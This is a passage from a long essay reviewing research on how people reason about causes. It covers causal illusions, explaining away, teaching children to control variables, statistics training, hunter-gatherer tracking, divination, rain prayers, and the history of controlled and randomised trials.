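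People often create this imbalance themselves. In many versions, participants play a doctor who decides which patients get the drug, and they give it to most of them. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* reports that participants who knew the drug had side effects used it less often and did not overestimate how well it worked. They were no better at reasoning about causes than the other participants, but they had collected better data. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, which tests a school course against such illusions, suggests that getting students to treat only about half of the patients may be the key to reducing the illusions. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* found, among 64 psychology students, that believers in the paranormal collected more lopsided data than non-believers and had stronger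 illusions. This fits the suggestion in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* that such illusions may underlie many everyday superstitions.

Some of the illusion may come from how psychologists measure it. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who correctly thinks the drug is useless has to choose 0, so doubt or carelessness can only raise the average. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* concludes that these scales exaggerate the effect. Doubt is also sometimes reasonable. If only 8 patients went without the drug and 6 of them recovered, the true recovery rate without it could easily be 50%, in which case the drug would help. Cheng notes that when a test can't reveal whether something is a cause, people say they are uncertain if the scale offers that option, and otherwise choose a rating near the middle. Someone who gives a useless drug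 a 40 might therefore sometimes mean that they can't tell whether it works.

I doubt that this explains all of it. A price tag carries no information about the patients in front of you, and the illusion persists after long training, which should remove most reasonable uncertainty.

That persistence is also hard to explain with associative theories. Rescorla and Wagner's model can produce an illusion early on, but not one that lasts. In the model, a drug that accompanies the first few recoveries gains associative strength. As patients go on recovering without it, recovery becomes associated with the general surroundings instead, and the drug's strength falls back towards zero.

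### The second explanation

Another weakness appears when an effect has two possible causes. Suppose it rains on half of all nights, a sprinkler runs on half of all nights regardless of the rain, and either one wets the lawn, but nothing else does. Four kinds of night are equally likely: rain only, sprinkler only, both and neither. If the lawn is wet in the morning, "neither" is impossible. Rain fell in two of the remaining three cases, so its probability is 2/3. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the night was either "sprinkler only" or "both", and the probability of rain drops to 1/2. If you learn instead that the sprinkler did not run, it must have rained.

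This is explaining away, which some children can do by the age of five with blocks on a blicket detector. Adults often do it less than they should. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) measure it in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present, given that the effect has occurred. For the wet lawn, the difference is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. It was about 0.1 for 48 New York University undergraduates who answered questions of this form about the weather, the economy and society.

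Nobody had told these students how common or how reliable the causes were, so 0.1 isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each wet the lawn only half the time, and other things, such as dew, wet it on 30% of nights. The probability of rain on a wet morning is then 0.68 if the sprinkler was off and 0.56 if it was on, a gap of only 0.12. Dettki and colleagues find signs that people allow for unmentioned causes and treat the stated ones as unreliable, which is often wise outside the laboratory.

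But people also explain away too little when they know the probabilities. In 2016, Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie had participants learn the relations among three events from many examples, then asked them questions about those events. Participants' answers generally changed in the right direction when they should have changed, but explaining away was one of the inferences they often got wrong.

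People also see connections where a causal graph implies there are none. If you haven't seen the lawn, learning that the sprinkler ran should not change your estimate of whether it rained. If you already know that a day is sunny, learning what the resident is wearing should not change your estimate about ice cream. People's estimates tend to shift in both cases, as if one thing in the graph made all the others more likely.

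Bob Rehder reported five experiments on these errors in 2014. The tendency was small but persistent, and hurrying people did not affect it, so it wasn't just a result of answering too fast. About a quarter of the participants made about 60% of the errors. These participants come closest to fitting the strong cultural claim, because they often considered only whether things went together, even after reading what caused what.

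Some of these errors may be reasonable. If the sun is out and the resident is still in long trousers, perhaps they are ill, and ill people buy less ice cream. Someone who thinks of this has added a hidden cause to the graph, and on the new graph the clothes *are* informative. *Chain Versus Common Cause*, by Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, cites earlier work in which people's departures from the official graph depended on whether they thought the same mechanism produced two effects. People who followed only correlations would not take mechanisms into account.

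Keshmirian and colleagues asked more than 300 adults in Britain and the United States how likely it was that, for example, more loan defaults lead to more inflation. People gave answers about 8 points higher out of 100 if they had also read that high interest rates lead to defaults, although the cause of defaults is irrelevant to whether they lead to inflation. The researchers suggest that a cause in the middle of a chain looks more like a dependable mechanism. The evidence for the effect is weak. It was statistically significant, but the Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, slightly favoured no effect.

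### Reading about other people's studies

Most adults read that people who do one thing are more likely to have another, or that researchers have found a "link". They seldom see patients' records one at a time. Evans's description fits rather well here. In 2015 April Bleske-Rechek and colleagues gave students and members of the public short descriptions of research. Some described experiments that assigned treatments at random, and others described studies that only measured two things. Readers drew causal conclusions about equally often from both.

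Colleen Seifert and colleagues reported in 2022 that advanced psychology students made the same mistake. Although the students were taking a course in research methods and most could presumably have said that correlation is not causation, they often accepted a causal claim in a short news report when the study behind it had found only a correlation.

Written reports lack nearly everything that helped people in the other experiments. Readers can't intervene, and no coloured liquid draws their attention to a rival cause. They have to think of one themselves, and they have little reason to when the causal story already makes sense. News reports also often use causal language. A reader who believes "coffee protects the heart" because a newspaper printed it may have reasoned badly about a correlation, or may just have trusted the newspaper.

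### Errors that fit the weak claim

A defender of the strong cultural claim could cite all these failures as support. According to that claim, untrained people can't distinguish observing something from making it happen, so they would mistake a correlation in a newspaper for a cause. Taken alone, that mistake is consistent with the claim.

But people don't treat all correlations alike. Cheng points out that sunrise reliably follows the rooster's crow, yet nobody thinks the crowing causes the sunrise. Most people who use a barometer to predict the weather know that moving its needle won't bring rain. Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell (2006), in *Beyond the Information Given*, argue that people who learned only which events vary together could not make such distinctions. The Göttingen students made them about invented substances, so they can't have been repeating something they had already heard.

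Rating the useless drug above zero is a different kind of error, because the data contain no correlation and an accurate tracker of correlations would have rated it zero. People tend to find too many causes rather than too few, as Lange and Kording observed. But a clumsy tracker who counted only the recoveries among treated patients would make the same mistake. The evidence against the strong claim therefore comes mainly from the successes, and the errors show where untrained reasoning fails.

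These findings fit the weak claim fairly closely. People allow for a rival cause when they can see it, and they can predict what an intervention would do when they know the causal graph. They have trouble when they must think of the rival cause themselves, work out the graph from frequencies, or notice that the comparison group is too small. Control groups, random assignment and statistical tests address these problems. Evans's word "ubiquitous" is fair for news reports and for cases where most patients take a drug and most recover, but it is too strong for causal reasoning in general.

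These studies don't show what people can do without schooling. The participants were students in Göttingen, Providence, Austin, New York and Spain, or adults who sign up for online studies in Britain and the United States. Some were studying psychology, which usually includes courses on research methods. They still made mistakes after at least twelve years of education, so ordinary schooling doesn't remove those mistakes. Their successes are harder to interpret, because school science might have taught them to think about interventions. The two-year-olds at the puzzle box had learned no science, but their problem was far simpler than the one about sonin.

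Researchers could ask adults who have never been to school the rocketship question, but they might mistake a refusal to imagine things for a failure to understand causes. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave simple reasoning problems to farmers in Central Asia who couldn't read, and many declined to draw any conclusion about places they had not seen. A fairer test would use a real machine with a part that the experimenter could jam while participants watched.

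## What schooling in experiment and statistics changes

The weak cultural claim implies that people struggle with confounded data until someone teaches them methods for handling it. The method psychologists have studied most is control of variables, which means changing one factor at a time while holding the others fixed.

### Two ramps

Suppose you want to know whether a ball rolls further from a steep ramp than from a shallow one. You build one ramp that is steep and smooth and another that is shallow and rough. The ball from the first rolls 100 centimetres and the ball from the second rolls 60. This doesn't tell you what the slope did, because the surfaces were different too. If steepness adds *s* centimetres and smoothness adds *r*, the test gives one equation with two unknowns:

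s + r = 40

Steepness might account for all 40 centimetres or none. If you make both ramps smooth and change only the slope, *r* drops out and the difference in distance is *s*.

Slope and surface are confounded here, as clothes and weather were in the ice cream town, but this time the experimenter caused the problem and can easily fix it. Control of variables is a more basic method than random assignment because it deals only with factors that someone has thought of and can hold constant. Random assignment also breaks the link between the cause being tested and factors nobody has noticed.

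### Growing up is not enough

In Geneva, Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget gave children a pendulum and asked what made it swing faster or slower. The children could change the length of the string, the weight, the height of release and the strength of the push, but only the length matters much. Young children often thought their push decided the speed. Older children noticed the effect of length but changed several things at once. For example, they compared a heavy weight on a long string with a light weight on a short one, so they drew wrong conclusions about weight. Few children tested one factor at a time before about age 14.

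In a book that appeared in English in 1958, Inhelder and Piaget attributed this to a new stage of thinking, formal operations, in which adolescents consider all the possible combinations of factors before testing any. Inhelder and Piaget thought instruction could not make this stage come earlier, according to Schwichow, Croker and colleagues (2016), in *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy*. If so, young people would acquire the method at much the same age whether or not anyone taught it, which would count against the weak claim.

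But many adults never use the method consistently. In 1995 Deanna Kuhn and colleagues had adults and fourth graders (aged nine or ten) investigate how several factors affected an outcome. Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, report that even after 20 sessions over ten weeks, fewer than 75% of the adults' conclusions and fewer than 25% of the children's were valid. Piaget himself suggested in 1972 that adults might reach formal operations only in fields that suited their talents or work.

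Performance also depends on the content of the problem. Schwichow and colleagues cite several studies in which primary school children chose controlled experiments and interpreted them correctly when the results agreed with their beliefs. Children and adults did much worse when the evidence conflicted with their beliefs. A person can therefore control variables in one problem and fail to in the next, which is hard to explain if the ability arrives all at once.

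### Teaching children to make fair tests

Chen and Klahr tested whether instruction could teach children what practice had not. In their study, 87 children aged seven to ten from two private schools in Pennsylvania compared springs, ramps or sinking objects. Each task had four factors with two values each. On the ramps, for example, the children could change the slope, the surface, the starting point and the type of ball.

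All the children first tried to design tests. The experimenter then showed one group examples of good and bad comparisons, asked the children to judge them, and explained why each was good or bad. These children also answered questions about every test they designed, such as whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. A second group answered the questions without the explanation, and a third group only designed tests.

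In the trained group, the share of properly controlled tests rose from 34% to 65%. About a week later, it was still 61% with one new set of equipment and 64% with another. The other groups did not improve significantly. Training also helped the children learn about the springs, ramps and sinking objects themselves, presumably because a controlled test gives a result they can interpret.

Seven months later, teachers at one school gave a written test about plants, baking, model aeroplanes, drink sales and running. Among children who had been in fourth grade during the experiment, 79% of the trained children got at least 13 of 15 answers right, compared with 15% of their untrained classmates. Among those a year younger, the figures were 40% and 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is less reliable than the original experiment, because the trained children had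 volunteered for the study and their classmates had not.

Even before training, the children had done better than chance. Suppose a child testing the effect of a spring's length picks two springs of different lengths but chooses everything else at random. Only one of the four springs of the other length matches the first spring in every other way, and only one of the three weights left matches the weight hung on the first spring. The chance of a controlled test is therefore 1/4 × 1/3, or about 8%. The second graders ran controlled tests 26% of the time, the third graders 34% and the fourth graders 48%.

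Among the children who answered questions but had no training, 63% designed a controlled test and explained that they had kept the other factors the same at least once, nearly as many as in the trained group (70%). But after their first success, the untrained children failed to do this again on 68% of later tests, compared with 24% for the trained children. Training seems to have helped the children do more consistently what most of them could already do occasionally.

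### What 72 studies found

Schwichow and colleagues combined 72 studies of teaching control of variables, with 5,355 students aged 6 to 24. On average, teaching raised scores by 0.61 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 73% of untrained students. Removing the most extreme 5% of comparisons had lowered the estimate by a fifth, so it depends somewhat on which results count as outliers.

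The benefit was about the same for students of different ages, for same-day and later tests, and for familiar and new material. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but most of it comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways. An earlier review had found that students did better on the tasks they had practised.

Some details suggest that students already had some of the ability before the lessons. Courses lasted from 25 minutes to 35 hours, and longer ones did not produce larger gains, although they usually taught other things as well. Telling students the rule made no clear difference. Teaching worked better when the teacher led students to see that something was wrong with their own experiments (0.80 standard deviations, against 0.53 without this), but almost all of those lessons also included demonstrations of good experiments, so the effects of the two methods are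 hard to separate. Schwichow and colleagues suggest that students mainly need reminders to use "a reasoning strategy they may already know". They cite a 2005 study by Kuhn and David Dean in which suggesting that students focus on one factor at a time was enough to speed up learning.

A reminder can only help students who already know something about fair tests, and most of these students had been at school for years. Of the 72 studies, 41 came from the United States and most of the others from Europe or Israel. These studies therefore can't show whether children without any schooling have the same partial grasp of a fair test.

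### What children may be trying to find out

Preschoolers who stood glued beads on end to test them one at a time seem more skilled than seven-year-olds who change everything on a ramp at once. Psychologists may have scored the older children unfairly, which could explain the difference.

In an experiment Judith Tschirgi published in 1980, a character bakes a cake with honey, wheat flour and butter. It turns out well, and he thinks the honey was responsible and the flour and butter made no difference. Participants choose what he should bake next to prove it. The only choice Tschirgi counted as a good test was to replace the honey and keep everything else the same. Children and adults made this choice in versions of the story where the cake turned out badly. When it turned out well, they preferred to keep the honey and change the other ingredients, perhaps because they cared more about getting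 another good cake than about testing his idea.

Lapidow and Walker (2020) argue in *The Search for Invariance* that baking a second cake with the same honey but different flour and fat can also be informative. Learners need to know whether an effect will hold in other settings, and the second cake helps them find out. It also tests the part of the character's hypothesis about whether the flour and fat matter. In another study they describe, sixth graders tested whether coffee grounds are good for plants by adding them to several kinds of plant. Without an untreated plant for comparison, this can't show that the coffee grounds helped, but it can show whether different kinds of plant do well with them.

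This explanation does not fit the results for bad cakes well. Someone testing whether honey has the same effect in every recipe should keep the honey whether the cake was good or bad, but people kept it mainly when the cake was good. A preference for good cakes explains that more simply.

Lapidow and Walker (2022), in *Clarifying the Causal Logic of a Classic Control of Variables Task*, designed a test in which participants had to choose between a good outcome and useful information. Three new blocks made a machine play music, and a character thought that only the square one was a blicket, a block that makes the machine play. Participants could replace a block with a known blicket, which guaranteed music but revealed nothing, or with a known inert block, which might stop the music but would be informative. They made this choice once for the square block and once for the other two.

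If participants had guessed, a quarter of them would have made the informative choice both times. Without any training, 62% of second graders, 69% of fourth graders and 92% of adults did so, though the children's figures came from a sample that was not yet complete. So most of them did not simply choose the outcome they liked. But they had only two ready-made options each time, and recognising a good test is easier than designing one. The search for effects that hold across settings also can't explain Chen and Klahr's results, because the experimenter had told those children which factor to test, and comparing two ramps that differ in every respect doesn't show whether that factor's effect holds anywhere.

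Changing one factor at a time isn't always the best strategy. Suppose exactly one of eight switches works a lamp. Testing them one at a time could take seven tries, but turning on half of the remaining candidates each time always finds the switch in three. If each switch has an even chance of working, turning on four at once lights the lamp 94% of the time, so the test reveals very little. Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, studied 104 children aged 7 to 13 and found that they adjusted their tests to how many causes they expected. Some apparent failures to control variables may therefore be sensible ways to save time.

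Recent work also finds the beginnings of the skill before formal schooling. Sobel, Köksal and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Between Representational and Advanced Theory of Mind and Scientific Reasoning*, cite an experiment that gave children a simpler version of the ramps task and plenty of support. About half of the five- and six-year-olds designed controlled tests, but the four-year-olds struggled.

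Sobel and colleagues followed 203 children in Germany from age four to seven and a half, by which time 158 remained. In one task, two bricks glued together lit up a box, and the child had to find out whether the top brick was responsible. The child could test a pair in which only the top brick was different or a pair in which both were. Four-year-olds who better understood that people can have false beliefs did better on scientific reasoning at five and a half. Their early understanding also predicted later scientific reasoning indirectly, through their understanding of minds at seven and a half. These links remained after the researchers controlled for language ability and self-control.

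One interpretation is that children can't plan a test until they can recognize that their own belief might be wrong. The study can't establish this because it didn't manipulate when children came to understand false beliefs. But if it is true, and Heyes is right that children learn from other people how to understand minds, ordinary social learning might contribute to experimental skill long before any science lesson.

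### Statistics lessons and graduate school

In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett tested whether brief training in the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, would improve people's reasoning about everyday problems. Some participants learned the rule, some studied worked examples, and some did both. Either kind of training led people to reason statistically more often and better, and the combination worked best. Examples about one kind of problem also helped with other kinds.

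People usually know when they are being tested on what they have just learned, so the researchers also tested students without telling them. They telephoned students in a university statistics course, some at the start of term and others at the end, and claimed to be doing a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's best newcomer usually does less well in his second year. The statistical answer is that a player who beats every other newcomer has probably had good luck as well as talent, and the luck is unlikely to last. A causal answer would be that fame or overconfidence hurt his play. The share of students who gave a statistical answer roughly doubled over the term, though most still gave a causal one.

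Fong and colleagues thought that training worked so quickly because people already have a rough version of the rule. Most people would trust a restaurant's reputation more after ten good meals than after one. But hardly anyone seems to apply the same idea to the baseball player without help, and most students still looked for a cause even after a term of statistics. For this problem, people may need to learn something closer to a new idea. A later study by Fong and Nisbett found that the benefit for unfamiliar kinds of problem shrank within two weeks but did not disappear.

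In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett studied longer training by testing graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan when they began and again two years later. Some questions were about science and others about everyday life. In one, a mayor praises his police chief because crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. To see why, a student has to ask what would have happened under a different chief, and use the other cities as a control group.

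Psychology students' scores on questions about statistics and research methods rose by about 70%, and medical students' by about 25%. Law and chemistry students' scores barely changed. All four groups had aged and studied for two years, so neither age nor study in general can explain the difference. But the students had chosen their subjects, and those who chose psychology might have been readier to learn statistics and research methods.

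Chemistry students do plenty of experiments but didn't improve, so laboratory experience isn't enough. Lehman and colleagues suggested that chemists can usually isolate a cause and get the same result each time, whereas psychologists and doctors deal with people who differ in many ways. The results support the weak claim well, because the students who improved were those whose training dealt with uncertain causes and confounded data, and they applied it to problems outside their field. The results don't support the strong claim, because the law and chemistry students could presumably tell causes from correlations in simpler cases.

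### A miracle piece of metal

Matute's group has also tried to teach adolescents to resist the illusion of causality. *Illusions of causality* describes how the researchers presented a piece of ordinary ferrite to students as a product that would improve physical and mental abilities. The students tried it in several exercises and became convinced that it worked. The researchers then revealed the trick, which gave the students a good reason to listen, and taught them how they could have tested the product properly.

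In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, half of the students judged a useless medicine before a debiasing class and half after it. Those who had already taken the class had a weaker illusion that the medicine worked. They had also given it to fewer patients, so some of the improvement may have come from collecting better data.

*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that a later class for undergraduates also worked when students could only watch the cases, not choose who got the medicine. These students must have interpreted the same data differently, probably by paying more attention to patients who recovered without treatment.

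*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* notes that the original class closely resembled its test. A student who has just learned to be suspicious of one miracle product may well be suspicious of the next. The undergraduate version also weakened some paranormal beliefs, which suggests a somewhat wider effect. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* found that high school students still had weaker causal illusions six months later. The classes taught students, who already understood that causes make a difference, to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause.

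### Different thinking, same marks

Changing how people reason does not always improve how others judge their work. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance at a European university. Some classes played a short game that taught them to set out a chain of causes, explain why each step works and say what would show that the claim was false. Other classes answered the same questions without instruction or feedback. Some classes in each group could also use ChatGPT, a chatbot made by OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked.

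The students then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how the university shop could reach more alumni. Compared with untrained students who had no chatbot, the trained students scored 0.55 standard deviations higher for explaining mechanisms and 0.85 higher for saying when their claims would fail. Their ideas were also more varied.

Twenty master's students, mostly from management and marketing, scored the advice on a scale from 1 to 5. Causal training did not raise the scores and may have lowered them slightly. It also did not bring the advice closer to the recommendations of a marketing professor, a shop manager and a former student with relevant expertise. Access to ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.86 points, from 2.09. Raters tended to give lower scores to advice that explained mechanisms, said when an idea would fail, or differed from everyone else's.

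These results don't show that causal reasoning is useless in business. The raters judged how well the advice met standard marketing criteria, and nobody tested whether it sold more sweatshirts. The trial tested whether students would write about causes in a particular way soon after learning to do so, when the researchers had explicitly asked them to use what they had learned. It didn't test whether training helped them separate causes from correlations, because they had no sales figures to interpret and no confounder to find. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each condition, and with only 13 classes, differences between classes could have affected the results.

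A game of 12 questions probably prompted first-year undergraduates to use an ability they already had, imagining how a plan might fail, rather than giving them that ability. The chatbot alone did not lead students to explain mechanisms or say when their claims would fail. But students who had both the training and the chatbot did these things at least as much as those with training alone, so having a chatbot to write for them did not stop them from using what they had learned.

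## How controlled experiment arose, and how people reasoned before it

The controlled trial is less than three centuries old, and doctors did not regularly assign treatments at random until the 1940s. If people need such methods to tell causes from correlations, earlier hunters, farmers and physicians could hardly have done so.

### Reading tracks

The !Xõ, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari in southern Africa, seldom kill an animal outright. They shoot it with a poisoned arrow, and the poison takes 6 to 48 hours to work, so two to four men may have to follow the wounded animal for days. On stony ground the trail may be a disturbed pebble or a bent blade of grass. Liebenberg (1990), in *The Art of Tracking*, argued that trackers have to imagine themselves in the animal's position and form a hypothesis about what it was doing, because they can't read what happened directly from such signs.

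Building on Liebenberg's work, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes in *The roots of scientific reasoning* (2002) how hunters propose explanations of the signs, argue about them and look for further signs that would count for or against each one. Faint marks on a windy day might suggest a wildebeest, until someone recalls seeing a zebra nearby the previous afternoon. The !Xõ also learned what some jackal calls mean by studying the jackals' tracks the next day. *Tracking and the interpretation of spoor* (1997) reports a test in which a team of Ju/'Hoan San trackers got 98% of 569 reconstructions right.

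Carruthers argues that these hunters reason in much the same way as scientists. Both infer causes that nobody observed, and both prefer explanations that account for more of the evidence and fit what they already know. Nobody teaches young trackers these standards. Boys practise on the tracks of insects and lizards around the camp and hear men describe hunts, but Carruthers thinks the boys could not understand the stories without already having some idea of what makes an explanation good. He concludes that the standards are largely innate. On his view, science required printing, instruments, leisure and open debate, but no major change in how people think. He accepts that tracking is not a science, because hunters want to catch one animal rather than discover general laws.

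The weakest step in the argument is inferring "innate" from "untaught". A boy who misreads a lizard's trail doesn't find the lizard, so he could learn from his own mistakes which explanations to trust. Tracking would then be a product of individual learning, which wouldn't support the strong cultural claim either.

Tracking also differs from the ice cream problem because a tracker already knows that hooves leave prints and doesn't have to work this out from hundreds of cases. He also learns within a few days whether his hypothesis was right, by seeing whether the animal is at the end of the trail. A physician whose patient recovers can't tell as clearly whether the treatment worked. Carruthers lists the belief that theories need experimental tests among the minor changes that science required, but for problems with confounders it is a major change.

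### Science and its rules

Liebenberg (2013), in *Tracking Science*, argues that prehistoric hunter-gatherers used scientific reasoning to track animals. This would explain how humans evolved the ability, which is puzzling if hunter-gatherers lived by superstition and had no use for such reasoning. Gopnik, in *The Scientist as Child*, explains the ability differently, arguing that evolution gave young children powerful ways of learning that scientists later exploited.

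*The baby in the lab-coat* (Faucher, Mallon and colleagues, 2002) argues against Gopnik's explanation of why modern science arose so late. Gopnik holds that a child's or scientist's next theory depends on the current theory, the evidence, and inborn ways of revising theories. But people in 1492 had the same inborn abilities as people today, and science as we know it did not exist. Gopnik attributed the delay to a shortage of evidence, which new instruments, better communication and more leisure later relieved. Faucher and colleagues reply that China had all of these much earlier, including well-paid astronomers and excellent transport, but did not develop modern science.

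They think the missing factor was norms, or shared rules about how to investigate and what to believe. The Royal Society, which English natural philosophers founded in 1660, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, "on no man's word". Its members wanted to look at nature instead of interpreting Aristotle. They also had rules about whom to trust, some of which were bad. Robert Boyle rejected the testimony of common divers when it contradicted his theory of water pressure, but tried to accommodate gentlemen's reports about icebergs that also conflicted with his theories. Children learn such norms, and most of their science, from their elders. Many people know that DNA is a double helix, for example, but couldn't give any evidence for it.

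The comparison with China is the weakest part of this argument. China and Europe differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of norms. Faucher and colleagues also cite experiments in which East Asians and Americans reasoned differently, but the participants lived in the late twentieth century. In one experiment, Chinese participants judged correlations between objects on a screen more accurately than Americans did. If that difference is old, difficulty detecting correlations did not hold Chinese science back.

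Faucher and colleagues allow, for the sake of argument, that Gopnik may be right about young children. Their argument is about science as an institution, so it doesn't refute Carruthers. He also rejects the idea that children are little scientists, pointing out that scientists depend on colleagues and written records, which young children don't have. The two chapters are largely compatible, since hunters could have an old ability to test explanations and science could still need new rules about when to use it.

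### A second opinion from a sheep's shoulder blade

Good trackers may also consult diviners, who use supernatural methods to discover hidden facts. In southwest China, for example, a diviner may identify the spirit that is making someone ill. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people use divination as a technology and care whether it gives the right answers. Of 76 Wa and Yi villagers they report on, 96% said some diviners were better than others. When 47 Yi adults estimated how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64%.

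The Yi also check one divination against another. One diviner stirs an egg yolk into water and reads from the bubbles which animal the patient should sacrifice. A doubtful client can then ask a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads from the cracks whether the sacrifice will work. If the answer is no, the client repeats the process until the answer is yes. This can't show whether the sacrifice helps, even though it looks a little like replicating an experiment. To find out, someone would have to compare patients who made the sacrifice with patients who did not.

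Hong and Henrich built a computer model to show how careful people could go on overestimating such a practice. Each simulated person keeps a count of successes, α, and failures, β, and estimates the practice's success rate as α/(α + β). Suppose a culture makes a cure seem so plausible that people start as if they had already seen 20 successes and 1 failure. They then learn of 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed by chance. Their estimate falls to 30/121, or about 25%, which is still two and a half times the true rate of 10%. The next generation starts from 20 and 1 again, so the overestimate persists.

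Selective reporting makes useless practices look more effective. If 30 of 100 patients recover after a useless ritual and people keep quiet about 60% of the failures, everyone else hears of 30 successes and 28 failures. *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies* (Hong, 2022) found signs of this in Chinese records of predictions of unborn babies' sex. Guessing should be right about half the time, but the records contain far more correct predictions than wrong ones.

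People can also misread each other's behaviour. If recovery is worth ten times the diviner's fee, it makes sense for a client to pay even if he thinks the chance of success is only 15%. A neighbour who sees him pay can't tell whether he thinks the chance is 15% or 90%.

The people in the model never consider how often patients would recover anyway. Hong found that the Yi also overlooked what would happen by chance. He asked them about a diviner who had correctly predicted the sex of 50 out of 100 babies. More than a quarter rated the diviner's ability as high or very high, and fewer than 15% thought that random guessing would get 50 right. Students who overrate a useless drug make a similar mistake, despite years of schooling.

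Such people still learn from results. *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025) examines how diviners among the Nuosu, a Yi people, evaluate outcomes and refine their practices. But without a comparison group, people can end up keeping the versions of a practice that succeeded by luck.

### Praying until it rains

Chinese officials prayed for rain for some two thousand years. In a study in Hong's dissertation, Hong, Edward Slingerland and Joseph Henrich argue that these officials were trying to produce rain, not just performing a ceremony. According to the official history of the Sui dynasty, officials facing a spring or summer drought were to bathe, fast and pray, repeat the prayers if no rain had come after seven days, and eventually turn to local gods with a good record of bringing rain. The first Ming emperor threatened to wreck a god's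 shrine unless it rained within three days, and according to the record, it rained in time.

A procedure like this will usually seem to work eventually. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% in any week, whatever anyone does. If officials try four methods for a week each, there is a 59% chance that it will rain by the end of the month. If it does, they will naturally credit the method they tried last.

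Hong and colleagues point out that having many methods creates another problem. If rain follows 30% of all attempts by chance, and officials try each of twenty useless methods five times, there is a 46% chance that rain will follow at least one method four or five times. Officials who keep careful records would then have a good reason to prefer that method.

Some people saw the need to ask what would have happened without a supposed cause. The Chinese philosopher Xunzi did so in the third century BCE, about two thousand years before the first modern clinical trial. He wrote that rain after a sacrifice means nothing: "It is the same as not sacrificing and having it rain."

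Even comparing times with and without prayer can mislead. *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023) uses daily records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. In the month after the Catholic church there prayed for rain, the chance of notable rainfall on any given day was 71% higher than otherwise. In Murcia, rain becomes more likely as a dry spell goes on. The church tended to pray during droughts and continued until it rained, so its prayers predicted rain without causing it.

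In an invented example covering 1,000 weeks, the chance of rain is 30% in a week late in a drought and 10% in any other week, and prayer has no effect.

| Kind of week | Weeks with prayer | Of these, with rain | Weeks without prayer | Of these, with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in a drought | 160 | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Any other | 40 | 4 | 760 | 76 |
| **All weeks** | **200** | **52 (26%)** | **800** | **88 (11%)** |

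The length of the drought confounds the relationship between prayer and rain, so a townsperson who compared weeks with and without prayer would conclude that prayer more than doubles the chance of rain.

If people judge rituals in this way, rain rituals should be more common where, as in Murcia, rain becomes likelier during a drought. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues checked this for 1,208 ethnic groups. About 44% of the groups in such places had a rain ritual, compared with about 30% of groups elsewhere. The difference remained after they allowed for several features of geography and climate, though here too an unmeasured factor could be responsible. The groups elsewhere that pray for rain must have other reasons for doing so, and the mechanisms in Hong and Henrich's model could supply them.

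### Twelve sailors

Comparison groups are older than modern science. A Chinese book of medicines from 1061 describes a test of ginseng in which two people run together, one with ginseng and one without, to see which becomes short of breath. A comparison like this keeps people from crediting a treatment with something that would have happened anyway. But with only one runner in each group, the result may just show who was fitter.

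In 1747 the Scottish naval surgeon James Lind chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could find, and gave them the same basic diet in the same part of the ship. He divided them into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a medicinal paste, or oranges and lemons. After six days, one of the sailors eating fruit was fit for duty, and the other had recovered better than anyone given another remedy.

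In his trial, Lind kept known sources of difference constant, but he didn't say how he decided who got the fruit. A good comparison also doesn't automatically overcome a strong prior belief. Lind still believed afterward that damp air was a major cause of scurvy, and the navy didn't begin issuing lemon juice generally until 1795.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in 1843. Suppose several guests fall ill after a dinner. By his method of agreement, if oysters are the only thing they all ate, the oysters are probably the cause. This rules out anything that some of the sick guests did not eat. By his method of difference, if two guests ate the same meal except that only one had oysters, and only that one fell ill, the oysters made the difference. This rules out anything that both guests ate. Control of variables is the same idea as the method of difference.

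The method of difference requires two cases that are alike in every relevant way except one. Mill knew that such cases are rare outside a laboratory. He doubted, for example, that anyone would find two countries that differed only in their trade policy.

### Letting chance decide

One solution is to divide cases by lot instead of looking for identical ones. In a book published in 1648, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont challenged doctors who treated fevers by bloodletting. He proposed dividing several hundred patients by lot, treating half without bloodletting, and counting the funerals on each side. Nobody seems to have taken up the challenge.

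The British statistician Ronald Fisher turned random assignment into a general method in the 1920s and 1930s, while working at an agricultural research station. A field's soil varies from place to place, so a fertiliser may look effective only because it went on the better plots. Fertilising alternate strips doesn't always help, because old ploughing can leave fertility varying in strips too. Fisher instead chose at random which plots to fertilise.

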